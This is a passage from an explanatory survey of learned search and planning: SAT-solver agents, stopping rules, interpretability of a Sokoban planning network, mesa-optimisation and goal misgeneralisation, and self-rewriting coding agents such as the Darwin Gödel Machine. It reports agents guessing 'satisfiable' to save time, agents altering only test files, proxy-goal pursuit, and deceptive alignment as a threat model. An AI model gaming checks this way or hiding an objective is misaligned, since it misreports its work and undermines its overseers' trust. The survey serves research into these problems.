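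4. If every answer is correct, 800 processors run the version on 400 problems from the 2024 competition, which takes about an hour. The agents use the results to plan the next change.

Yu and colleagues then ran tests on the problems from the 2025 competition, which they had not used in development. Their three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 problems, compared with 334 for the competition's winner and 331 for the runner-up. All these counts come from the group's own runs, and on their computers the winner solved seven more problems than it had in the competition.

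The new problems work like the confirmation data of a Statistical Gödel Machine, so the improvement isn't just a good fit to the 2024 problems. But if the group picked the best three of its many versions by their 2025 scores, the lead would be partly luck.

The checks verify the solver's answers one at a time, which is far easier than proving its code correct but doesn't guarantee that it will always be right. No version that passed both rounds of checks gave a wrong answer on the competition problems.

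The agents depended heavily on rules that Yu and colleagues had written beforehand. In a preliminary run of 20 cycles without these rules, seven cycles failed and eight produced much worse solvers. Some agents tried to save time by stopping early and guessing that a formula was satisfiable. In the full system, the agents also revised the rules after each cycle, for example by forbidding a type of code that had caused a failure. SATLUTION could therefore change how it looked for improvements, but agents that used only their own rules did worse than those that started with the researchers' rules.

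The scores also affected what the agents improved. When the feedback emphasised the number of problems solved, the agents mainly got better at proving that formulas have no solution. After the group added PAR-2 and more detailed timings, the agents worked more on finding solutions quickly. By the end, they had added over 10,000 lines of code, including methods for choosing between heuristics while the solver runs. The group couldn't isolate the effect of any single change.

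### Search written out as text

A language model can also carry out a search itself by writing down what it tries. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model from scratch on records of searches in the game Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They produced the records with hand-written search programs. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, a search might try 7 × 2 = 14 and 14 − 3 = 11, which misses the target, then go back to the start and try 2 × 3 = 6 and 6 + 7 = 13.

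According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues trained a model on 500,000 search records, only 57% of which ended in a correct answer. Its accuracy was 25% higher than that of a model trained only on the best solutions, which never show what to do after a mistake. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) explains that records of an exhaustive search can be too long for a model to process, so the group used programs that leave shorter records but find fewer solutions.

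*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a broader proposal from the same year, Meta Chain-of-Thought. This proposal would train models on how to think as well as on the result, because a finished solution leaves out most of the search that led to it.

Qu and colleagues start from a weakness in existing reasoning models, which write out long lines of thought before answering. Developers often train these models with a reward for a correct final answer, so a useful step and a pointless detour earn the same reward if the answer is right. Qu and colleagues divided the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model into episodes, each a stretch of thought between words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They stopped the model after different numbers of episodes and made it answer at once. In solutions with more than 40 episodes,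 extra episodes often didn't raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Stopping sooner and taking a majority vote over several answers worked better.

Their training method adds a reward for progress:

progress(*z*) = *P*(correct if the model answers after episode *z*) − *P*(correct if it answers before *z*)

If an episode raises the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 50%, its progress is 0.2. This measure is much like the single-step value of a computation, without the penalty for computing. It has the same weakness, since an episode that helps only when combined with a later one shows no progress at first. The model still gets a reward for the final answer, which can give such episodes some credit.

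Qu and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters and measured their average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Further training | DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| Reward for the final answer | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| The same, with a penalty for length | 50.8% | not tested |
| Reward for the final answer and for progress | 55.9% | 47.1% |

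The progress reward improved accuracy by only about one percentage point over ordinary reinforcement learning, but the models needed only about two-thirds as many tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes) to reach the same accuracy. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, they needed about a fifth as many as the model before this training. Estimating progress requires more computation during training. In one version of the method, the group generated 20 answers from each stopping point.

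### Stopping and going back

Newer work tries to teach reasoning models when to stop. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) derives a rule that compares the value of answering now with the value of another step, after accounting for the resources that step uses. It shows that a fixed limit on the number of steps is generally worse than this rule if the value of another step varies from case to case. The proof assumes that the controller has access to these values, while a learned controller has to estimate them, and its estimates may be wrong.

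*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) compares a trained stopping rule, LearnStop, with a fixed token budget. With two models on simple mathematics problems, the better method depended on what counted as a full answer. The fixed budget did better when this was a short answer requested at the end of the reasoning, where LearnStop saved 8.2% with one model and nothing with the other. LearnStop did better when it was the longer response that the model writes by itself, saving 19.6% and 6.9%, against 9.4% and 5.2% for the fixed budget. Both models reasoned for fewer than 200 tokens on these problems, which left little to cut.

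*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) compares its rule with fixed budgets matched to the rule's token use. This is a stricter test because a learned rule can outperform these budgets only by using its tokens where they help most.

Some models learn to write less without losing accuracy. In one test in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 83.2% of answers right with an average of 4,882 tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 83.6% and cut the average to 3,907 tokens, while a version designed to make the model stop sooner reached 84.8% with 2,915. Four other methods of shortening the reasoning used about as few tokens but lowered accuracy to between 80.4% and 82.0%.

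A controller also has to distinguish useful corrections from aimless ones. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examines 6,000 solutions to AIME problems by Qwen3-8B. Some backtracking is normal in good reasoning, but repeated backtracking that clusters late in a solution is more worrying. A rule that stopped the model after a set number of corrections would therefore also cut off some useful ones.

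Models can backtrack without generating text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies Huginn, a model that thinks for longer by running the same layers repeatedly. Its probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice question show which answer it prefers after each repetition. In 32% of cases, the model first preferred one answer and then switched to another, and this backtracking improved accuracy by 34%. The answer it abandoned was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Replacing plausible wrong options with unrelated ones shortened the exploration by 54%, although nobody had programmed the model to search less on easier questions.

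## Planning that arises inside trained networks, and what it aims at

The Sokoban planners in the last section had search built in, either as a tree or as a model for simulating moves. A network can also learn to plan without either, if planning increases its reward. Researchers then have to work out from the trained network how it searches and what it searches for, because nobody specified either.

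### A Sokoban player without a planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to play Sokoban using only reward. The network has no model of the game and no search tree. Each of its layers has 32 channels, and each channel stores one number for every square of the board. A layer updates each square using the numbers on that square and its neighbours. The version later researchers have studied most has three layers, runs through them three times before every move, and carries its numbers over to the next move.

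After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels. An agent designed to imagine future moves with a learned model solved 84%, and a network whose structure copies a standard planning method solved 56%. The DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. On the hardest set of levels, a larger DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% but took ten hours.

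Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to handle unfamiliar situations, learn from little data and perform better with more time to compute. To test the last of these, they made the agent do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network could do more computation before the board changed. It then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. But a large collection of good heuristics might also pass these tests, so researchers had to look inside the network.

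### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found a similar effect. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 reduced the gain slightly. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions. The network solved some levels only with extra time. Without it, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels, which can make the rest of the level impossible.

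The agent also learned to give itself more time to plan by sometimes walking in a loop back to where it started, without touching a box. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and finishing a level gives a reward of 10, so a four-step loop is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points.

Several results suggest that most of these loops give the agent more time to think. Most loops began in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to think for six steps removed about three quarters of these early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained versions that could wait for a smaller penalty than moving, and these versions waited instead of walking for many of the steps. A few loops may still have been accidents.

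### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plan inside its network using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and, if so, the direction of the next push. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

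Each probe had 160 parameters and received only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer. It predicted future moves far better than a probe that received the picture of the board, so the network must have computed much of this information itself. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate when the network had extra time.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's plan. They built 200 levels for redirecting the agent and another 200 for redirecting a box. Each level had a short route and a long route, and the agent normally chose the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to squares at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level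 by the long route.

| What the researchers redirected | Patterns used | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The path of a box | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The network's ability to use extra time also developed alongside its plans. Bush and colleagues saved the network after every million steps of early training, and the versions with more readable plans solved more additional levels when given extra time.

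Their levels were simple and hand-made. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on about 24,000 positions from difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, but changing its prediction changed the box's direction only 49% of the time. The figure was 82.5% if they counted a success whenever at least one of the three alternative directions worked without obviously trapping the box. The network usually returned to a better plan once they stopped interfering, perhaps because the other squares still held the old plan.

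### How paths grow and die out

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied how the network makes its plan. They found that single channels contain the plan, so they didn't need probes. A high value in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. They identified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels. Clearing what these had stored from earlier steps lowered the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

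The network builds a plan in four stages:

1. It raises the values in path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, copy these values from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines, and other kernels add turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along the path, which weakens it and lets an alternative grow.
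4. If two directions compete on the same square, each reduces the other's value until only the stronger remains.

Suppose a path from a target runs up a corridor, turns right and hits a wall. The negative value at the wall spreads back to the last junction and weakens the route up the corridor, and the path then grows along the other branch. When researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive in one such level, the network planned a route straight through it. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85% of cases for channels that represent distant moves, but in only 49% for channels that represent the next few moves. Negative values in these short-term channels also have other uses, such as choosing between directions.

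The researchers also used this account to improve the network. Values fade as a path gets longer, so the network failed on long zigzag levels bigger than 15 × 15. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 strengthened the spread of values enough for the network to solve such levels up to 25 × 25. On a 40 × 40 level, with a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop. Four other networks trained from different random starts had similar channels and kernels. However, the account doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why tiny, apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change its plan.

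### Having a plan and comparing plans

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best. An agent could have a plan without searching, for example by forming one route and correcting it as problems arise.

They concluded, with low confidence, that their network doesn't search in this sense. They could not find a value that it assigned to each plan. The thinking time a level needed also didn't match the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, examines on it. Bush and colleagues found cases where the network planned an obvious route and then replaced it with a longer one that worked, but it could have been correcting a plan rather than comparing plans.

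The 2025 study provides better evidence that the network compares alternatives. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the path channels at once, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. The network therefore holds alternatives and selects one. It compares the strength of path segments on a square, but nobody has shown that it predicts the total reward of each complete plan.

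In chess, the evidence for look-ahead is also stronger than the evidence for comparing different lines of play. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program. They chose tactical puzzles that have a single best line and are hard to judge without considering later moves. They replaced parts of the network's internal activity and measured the effect on its choice of move. Replacing the activity at squares where pieces would move later in the line had an unusually large effect, so information about future moves was influencing the present one. They did not test whether the network compares different lines.

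Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to positions up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles that the network "forgets" and concludes that learned priors, roughly habits about which moves tend to be good, can override look-ahead.

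Language models have no board on which researchers can watch a path form. Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced computations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that, when writing poetry, the model represented words it would write later. *ParaScopes* (2025) counts this kind of analysis among the strongest evidence of planning in language models, though each traced explanation applies only to the prompt studied.

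*Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates two standards of evidence for planning in such models. The weaker standard requires that a probe can read information about later text from the model. The stricter one requires researchers to find a place where changing that information changes what the model goes on to write. The paper reports that earlier work had met the weaker standard for some models but had not established where the information is located or whether it moves. Even meeting the stricter standard would show only that the model uses a plan, not that it compared that plan with others.

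### Why training might produce a searcher

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on an internal objective. This internal objective is called the mesa-objective, and the objective that training rewards is called the base objective. A model is a mesa-optimiser only if it runs such a search internally, however well it performs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimiser, because the search for a suitable shape was done by its designer.

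They give two main reasons why training might produce a mesa-optimiser. One is variety. If a model has to deal with many different situations, training can't prepare a good response to each, while a model that searches can work out a response when it needs one. They illustrate this with a simple formula for the best amount of internal search:

*x*\* = arg max<sub>*x*</sub> [ (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x* ]

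*P* is the total optimisation that training can apply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. *N* is the number of situations, *x* is the optimisation the model itself performs in each, and *f*(*x*) is the optimisation training must use to produce a model that can do this. Training spreads the remaining *P* − *f*(*x*) bits across all *N* situations, but the model can apply all of *x* to the situation it is in.

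Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits and each bit of internal search takes 10 bits away from training. With five situations, training alone provides 200 bits for each. Each bit of search would give every situation one bit but remove two bits of training, so the best amount of search is zero. With 20 situations, training alone provides only 50 bits for each. Each bit of search now adds one bit and removes only half a bit, so it is best to use all of *P* for search, which provides 100 bits for each situation. The formula assumes that each situation needs a completely different policy. In practice, one heuristic often works in many situations, which makes search less necessary.

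The other reason is compression. A list of every turn through a large maze is long, while a program that can solve any maze may be short. If training favours short programs, it might produce a general maze solver even from a single maze. Hubinger and colleagues also note that gradient descent improves a model in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place. A penalty on running time would also work against search by favouring ready-made heuristics, whereas a memory that lasts from one step to the next would make search easier.

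A mesa-optimiser could have the wrong objective. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things earn the same reward in training, so training can't distinguish between them. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent would skilfully find its way to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned. The inner alignment problem is their term for the task of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

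### What search costs

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post on LessWrong, disputes the compression argument. A program's length doesn't determine how long it takes to run. A programmer may prefer a short program that tries many possibilities, because the programmer's time is worth more than the computer's. But gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is already fixed, such as 50 sequential steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Evaluating many candidates takes up some of that computation, which a good collection of heuristics might use better, and a shorter description of the search doesn't free any of it.

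Some replies concern what counts as search. The alignment researcher John Wentworth defines it as any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. His definition includes how people solve hard problems, which is largely by using subproblems and analogies while evaluating few complete solutions. The post's author reserves the word for methods that evaluate many candidates. Another commenter expects a mixture, in which a network learns heuristics that let it achieve a lot with a small amount of search.

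For the alignment problem, the number of candidates probably matters less than whether a model can find new ways to reach a wrong goal. According to the post, a model could still pursue goals without this kind of search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search leads to coherent objectives, but consider it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

Another reply is that networks with simple behaviour take up more of the space of possible parameters, so training from a random starting point is more likely to reach one. The author answers that gradient descent favours functions that are small by a mathematical measure of size, and that these functions need not have short descriptions. Neither side offers measurements that would settle this for large networks.

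The Sokoban results are consistent with both positions. The post makes an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes, and Sokoban is close to being one. The DRC trained on 900,000 generated levels in which one bad push can make the level unsolvable, and it has the memory that Hubinger and colleagues expected to help. Its loops also show that an agent may give up some reward to get more computation.

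However, planning takes unusually little computation in this network. Its layers update every square at once, so extending ten paths takes no more computation than extending one. It also applies the same small kernels to every square, so its designers had already imposed much of the compression that is supposed to lead to search. The algorithm may also have been easy to learn by gradient descent, because extending a path by one square is already useful. The mechanism that chooses between directions appeared within the first 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. These conditions may not hold for a language model, whose architecture has no grid of squares matching its task.

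### What the Sokoban network aims at

Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) claim to have found a mesa-optimiser that acts as an agent. They liken the values in the path channels to an internal estimate of how good each move is. Targets raise these values, obstacles lower them, and the network chooses the path with the highest values.

This internal measure differs from the reward used in training. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, which favours shorter routes, but the path channels do not represent route length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because values spread at a limited speed, so a short path connects first. To show this, the researchers set the network's memory so that two routes, of 13 and 7 squares, were each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when the longer had three squares left and the shorter had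 two.

In ordinary levels both routes start from scratch, so a preference for the first route to connect usually picks the shorter one. The two preferences gave different results here only because the researchers had set the memory by hand. This is a small, well-understood example of an internal preference that matches the training objective under normal conditions but not others. The mismatch is harmless, since six extra pushes add a penalty of about 0.6 and the box still reaches its target.

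A mesa-optimiser must explicitly represent its objective, so whether the DRC qualifies depends on how strictly one reads that requirement. The same numbers record the network's plan and determine how strongly the network prefers it. The researchers did not identify a separate objective that the network could use to evaluate other kinds of outcome. The results show that training can produce internal planning with a learned preference between paths, but not that the network has a goal it would pursue outside Sokoban.

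### When agents learn the wrong goal

Other experiments test more directly for goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its designers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent in a maze received a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

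The same happened in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats an earlier experiment and confirms that the trained agent runs to the end and usually ignores a coin placed in the middle. When the coin instead appeared anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to find it wherever it was.

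This remedy works if the designers know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides levels by whether they distinguish the true goal from a proxy, which here is collecting keys for their own sake. An agent with either goal behaves almost the same in a level with three keys and ten chests, but the proxy leads to long detours when there are ten keys and three chests. The paper proposes training the agent to keep its worst regret low, where regret is the gap between the reward it earns and the best possible reward. Pursuing the proxy produces high regret in levels that distinguish the two goals, so this training should give those levels more weight even if they are rare.

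These experiments show that an agent trained with the correct reward can competently pursue the wrong goal. They don't show that the agent searches internally. A policy that always runs right would behave like the CoinRun agent, and one that heads for the nearest key would behave much like the maze agent. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that best describes a system's behaviour from the objective it uses internally, and these experiments measure only the first.

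The argument about mesa-optimisation requires internal planning and a wrong goal in the same system, and neither set of experiments shows both. The Sokoban network plans internally but has a harmless preference, while the maze agent has a wrong goal but may not plan. The claim that pressure for compactness makes training produce searchers is also still a conjecture, since the DRC's structure and task could explain its planning without that pressure.

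Deceptive alignment, the possibility that worries Hubinger and colleagues most, would require a model to understand its training objective and act accordingly while keeping a different objective of its own. Nothing in the Sokoban, chess or maze experiments suggests that those networks can do this. Samuel Marks and colleagues found that a language model can represent a goal that guides what it writes, but they had trained the model to have a hidden objective, so the result doesn't show that such objectives arise by themselves.

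Researchers could test for planning towards a wrong goal on a small scale by applying the Sokoban methods to the agent that collects keys. If probes found routes to surplus keys several moves ahead, and erasing those routes made the agent plan new ones to the same keys, the agent would be planning towards the wrong goal. If the probes found only a tendency to turn towards nearby keys, heuristics would be the better explanation.

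## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code

Much of the search procedure in a language-model agent is ordinary code that people can read directly, whereas researchers needed probes to find the plans inside the Sokoban network. This code, together with its prompts and tools, forms the scaffold. The scaffold determines what input the model receives, how many attempts it makes at a task and which attempt the agent submits. A language model that can edit a SAT solver can also edit a scaffold, including the one it runs on.

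Most systems of this kind repeat the same loop:

1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. The parent, or a separate editing agent, studies records of the parent's work and changes a copy of its code.
3. The system runs the new agent, the child, on tasks that a program can mark.
4. It stores the child with its score and returns to the first step.

The language model itself usually stays frozen, because training one takes far more computation than editing a few files. The agents therefore only get better at using the model they already have.

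### A program that improves programs

An early version, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023), had no archive. It starts with a short program called the seed improver, which takes a program and a utility function *u* that scores programs, prompts a language model for several improved versions, and returns the best one. Because the improver is also a program, STOP runs it on its own code too.

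For this they needed a score for improvers. A good improver turns poor programs into good ones, so its score is the average utility of the programs it produces:

*û*(*I*) = average over tasks of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*))

Here *s* is the program that improver *I* starts from on each task. The next improver is the program the current one returns when given *û* and its own code. Each score takes many calls to the model. If an improver generates five versions of a program for each of ten tasks, one score takes 50 calls, and choosing among five new improvers takes 250.

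GPT-4, the model in these experiments, proposed several standard search methods for the improver. These included beam search, which keeps a few of the best candidates in each round, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but less often as time passes. On a small set of tasks, the improved improver produced significantly better programs than the seed improver did. GPT-4's training data probably included descriptions of these methods, so its contribution was to choose and adapt them. Zelikman and colleagues wrote that this was "not full recursive self-improvement", because the model itself never changed.

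### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used coding tasks so that a single score could serve two purposes. Changing the agent is itself a coding task, so they assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at changing itself. Their first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and had two simple tools. One ran shell commands, and the other could view or overwrite whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

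1. The system draws a parent at random from the archive. An agent's chance is proportional to *w* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(*α* − 0.5)</sup>) · 1/(1 + *n*), where *α* is the share of tasks it solved and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, together with the tests for that task and their results. It picks one general improvement and describes it as if for a software engineer.
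3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the two best agents in the archive, it attempts another 140.
5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

The formula gives more weight to agents that score well and have few children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27. A childless agent that solves only 20% still gets 0.05, so a change that lowers the score can lead to a better agent later. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

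The acceptance test in the last step is weak, but only about half of the children passed it. The benchmark score affects how often an agent becomes a parent and which agent the researchers report at the end.

The share of solved tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds, each of which produced one new agent. The 200 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects. The best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced by April 2025 solved 51.0% of the same tasks. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

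Most of the useful changes were modest engineering. The agent became able to view selected lines of a file and to replace particular strings instead of overwriting the whole file. Another change made the agent start again if its solution was empty or altered only the test files, up to three attempts in all. Later versions generated several solutions and had a model choose between them.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. One would expect this smaller gain if the winning agent scored well partly because of luck or a close fit to those 50 tasks. The SWE-bench result was not checked on the full benchmark, so its rise from 20% to 50% is probably also somewhat too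 large.

### Why the headline scores can't be compared

Robeyns and colleagues published the Self-Improving Coding Agent in the same year. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), each cycle starts by testing the agents on benchmarks and making the best one the editor. One of the editor's sub-agents studies the archive and proposes an improvement, another writes the code, and a separate step verifies it. The agent can edit its whole codebase and always builds on the best version so far, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes builds on a worse one.

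Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, report that its score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% isn't directly comparable, because the agents attempted different tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 200 tasks aren't a random sample. About three quarters come from the web framework Django and the rest from two other projects, so an agent can do well on them by being good at one kind of codebase.

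The choice of model matters even more. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the starting agent solved 68.3% of a 60-task subset before any rewriting. This is well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score, probably because the agent ran on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor, scored 56.7% in its designers' experiment and 73.3% when Liu and colleagues ran its method with Qwen. Only runs with the same model, tasks, starting agent and budget can show which search method is better.

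### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses an agent's benchmark score to estimate how good its descendants will be. In 2025, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reported that an agent's score often doesn't match how well its descendants perform. For example, a long list of special instructions may help an agent do well on the benchmark but make its code hard to improve further.

The paper proposes a measure called clade metaproductivity. A clade is an agent together with all its descendants, a term that goes back to the biologist Julian Huxley. To estimate the measure, the system adds up all the tasks that members of the clade have attempted and calculates the share they solved. In an invented example, two agents have three children each, and every agent has attempted 60 tasks:

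| Agent | Tasks it solved | Tasks its children solved | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 (60%) | 27, 24 and 21 | 108 of 240 (45%) |
| B | 27 (45%) | 30, 33 and 33 | 123 of 240 (51%) |

A has the best score of all eight agents, but its children all scored lower than A, while B's children all scored higher than B. The Darwin Gödel Machine's formula gives A a weight of 0.18 and B a weight of 0.09, so A is about twice as likely to become a parent again. B is the better parent by the clade measure, but the formula counts an agent's working children without using their scores.

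The Huxley-Gödel Machine doesn't simply choose the clade with the highest share. For each agent, it draws a random number from a Beta distribution, which centres on the clade's share and becomes narrower as results accumulate:

Beta(*κ*(1 + successes), *κ*(1 + failures))

The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent, a method called Thompson sampling. With *κ* = 1, B's draw would exceed A's about 91% of the time. Sampling gives clades with few results a chance to be selected, in case they are better than those results suggest.

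The machine also runs one task at a time instead of giving each child a fixed set of tests. It chooses which agent to test using a similar draw, based on each agent's own results. It creates a new agent only when *N<sup>α</sup>* is at least the number of agents in the archive, where *N* is the total number of task runs so far. If *α* is 0.5, the machine must have completed at least 400 task runs in total before it adds an agent to an archive of 20.

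*Huxley-Gödel Machine* includes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true value of the measure could imitate a Gödel machine's decisions. A real system has only an estimate, which is least reliable for new agents. Darzi and colleagues point out that an agent whose clade has no results yet gets a draw that averages 0.5, whatever edit produced the agent.

### Learning more from each result

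Choosing a better parent doesn't help much if the edit is poor. The Darwin and Huxley machines base each edit on a single failed task, which can have many causes. The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents but adds two kinds of edit. In one, the agent compares its own attempts at two different tasks and looks for a weakness that affects both. In the other, it compares its attempt at a task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another branch of the archive. If the other agent succeeded, the failing agent tries to work out what the successful one did differently, and writes its own version of that behaviour instead of copying the code.

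Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model in which each task depends on several parts of the scaffold. Suppose a failed task uses five parts and one of them is faulty. An editor that picks a part at random finds the fault 20% of the time. If a second failed task shares only two of these parts, including the faulty one, the editor can ignore the other three and find the fault 50% of the time. This works only if the two failures have the same cause, since otherwise the parts they share may all be sound.

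With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a budget of 24 new agents and 200 task runs, the results were:

| Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley method | Mendel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified subset | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The methods all took about the same time. On SWE-bench, the Mendel method solved three more of the 60 tasks than the Huxley method, so another run could easily reverse the order. Its lead on Polyglot is much larger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs, so neither gap is a reliable estimate of the Mendel method's advantage.

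Running agents takes most of the compute, so Darzi and colleagues try to recognise good edits before running them. Their system first makes 96 trial edits and tests each four times on 16 tasks. It then fits a simple formula to the results to predict a child's score from the parent's score and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. In each round of the search, it generates eight edits, runs only the one with the highest predicted score, and keeps the four best agents.

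They compared this method with Huxley-style selection in 12 runs per setting and measured the final agents on tasks not used in the search. On Polyglot with GPT-4o, the starting agent solved 22.0%, Huxley-style selection reached 25.7% and the new method 28.4%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 57.4%, 64.0% and 65.2%. The predictions were only weakly related to real scores, and the trial edits used about two thirds of the evaluations on Polyglot, but the comparison accounts for this because both methods had the same total budget.

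These gains of four to eight points are much smaller than those of the Darwin Gödel Machine (24 points) and the Mendel Gödel Machine (42 points) on their Polyglot subsets. Testing the winner on new tasks removes the luck from its score, which may explain part of the difference. The scaffold was also much simpler, with only a system prompt and a loop that allowed one retry.

Another way to reduce the number of evaluations is to learn from old data. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a system called Dream-RSI improves its rules for exploring by replaying records of earlier searches, while leaving the coding agent unchanged.

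### Editing the editor

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can rewrite the tools it uses to make changes, but not the step in which the model o1 decides what to change. The instructions for this step are about coding, so they are little help with other kinds of task. Also, an agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't necessarily get better at editing its own code.

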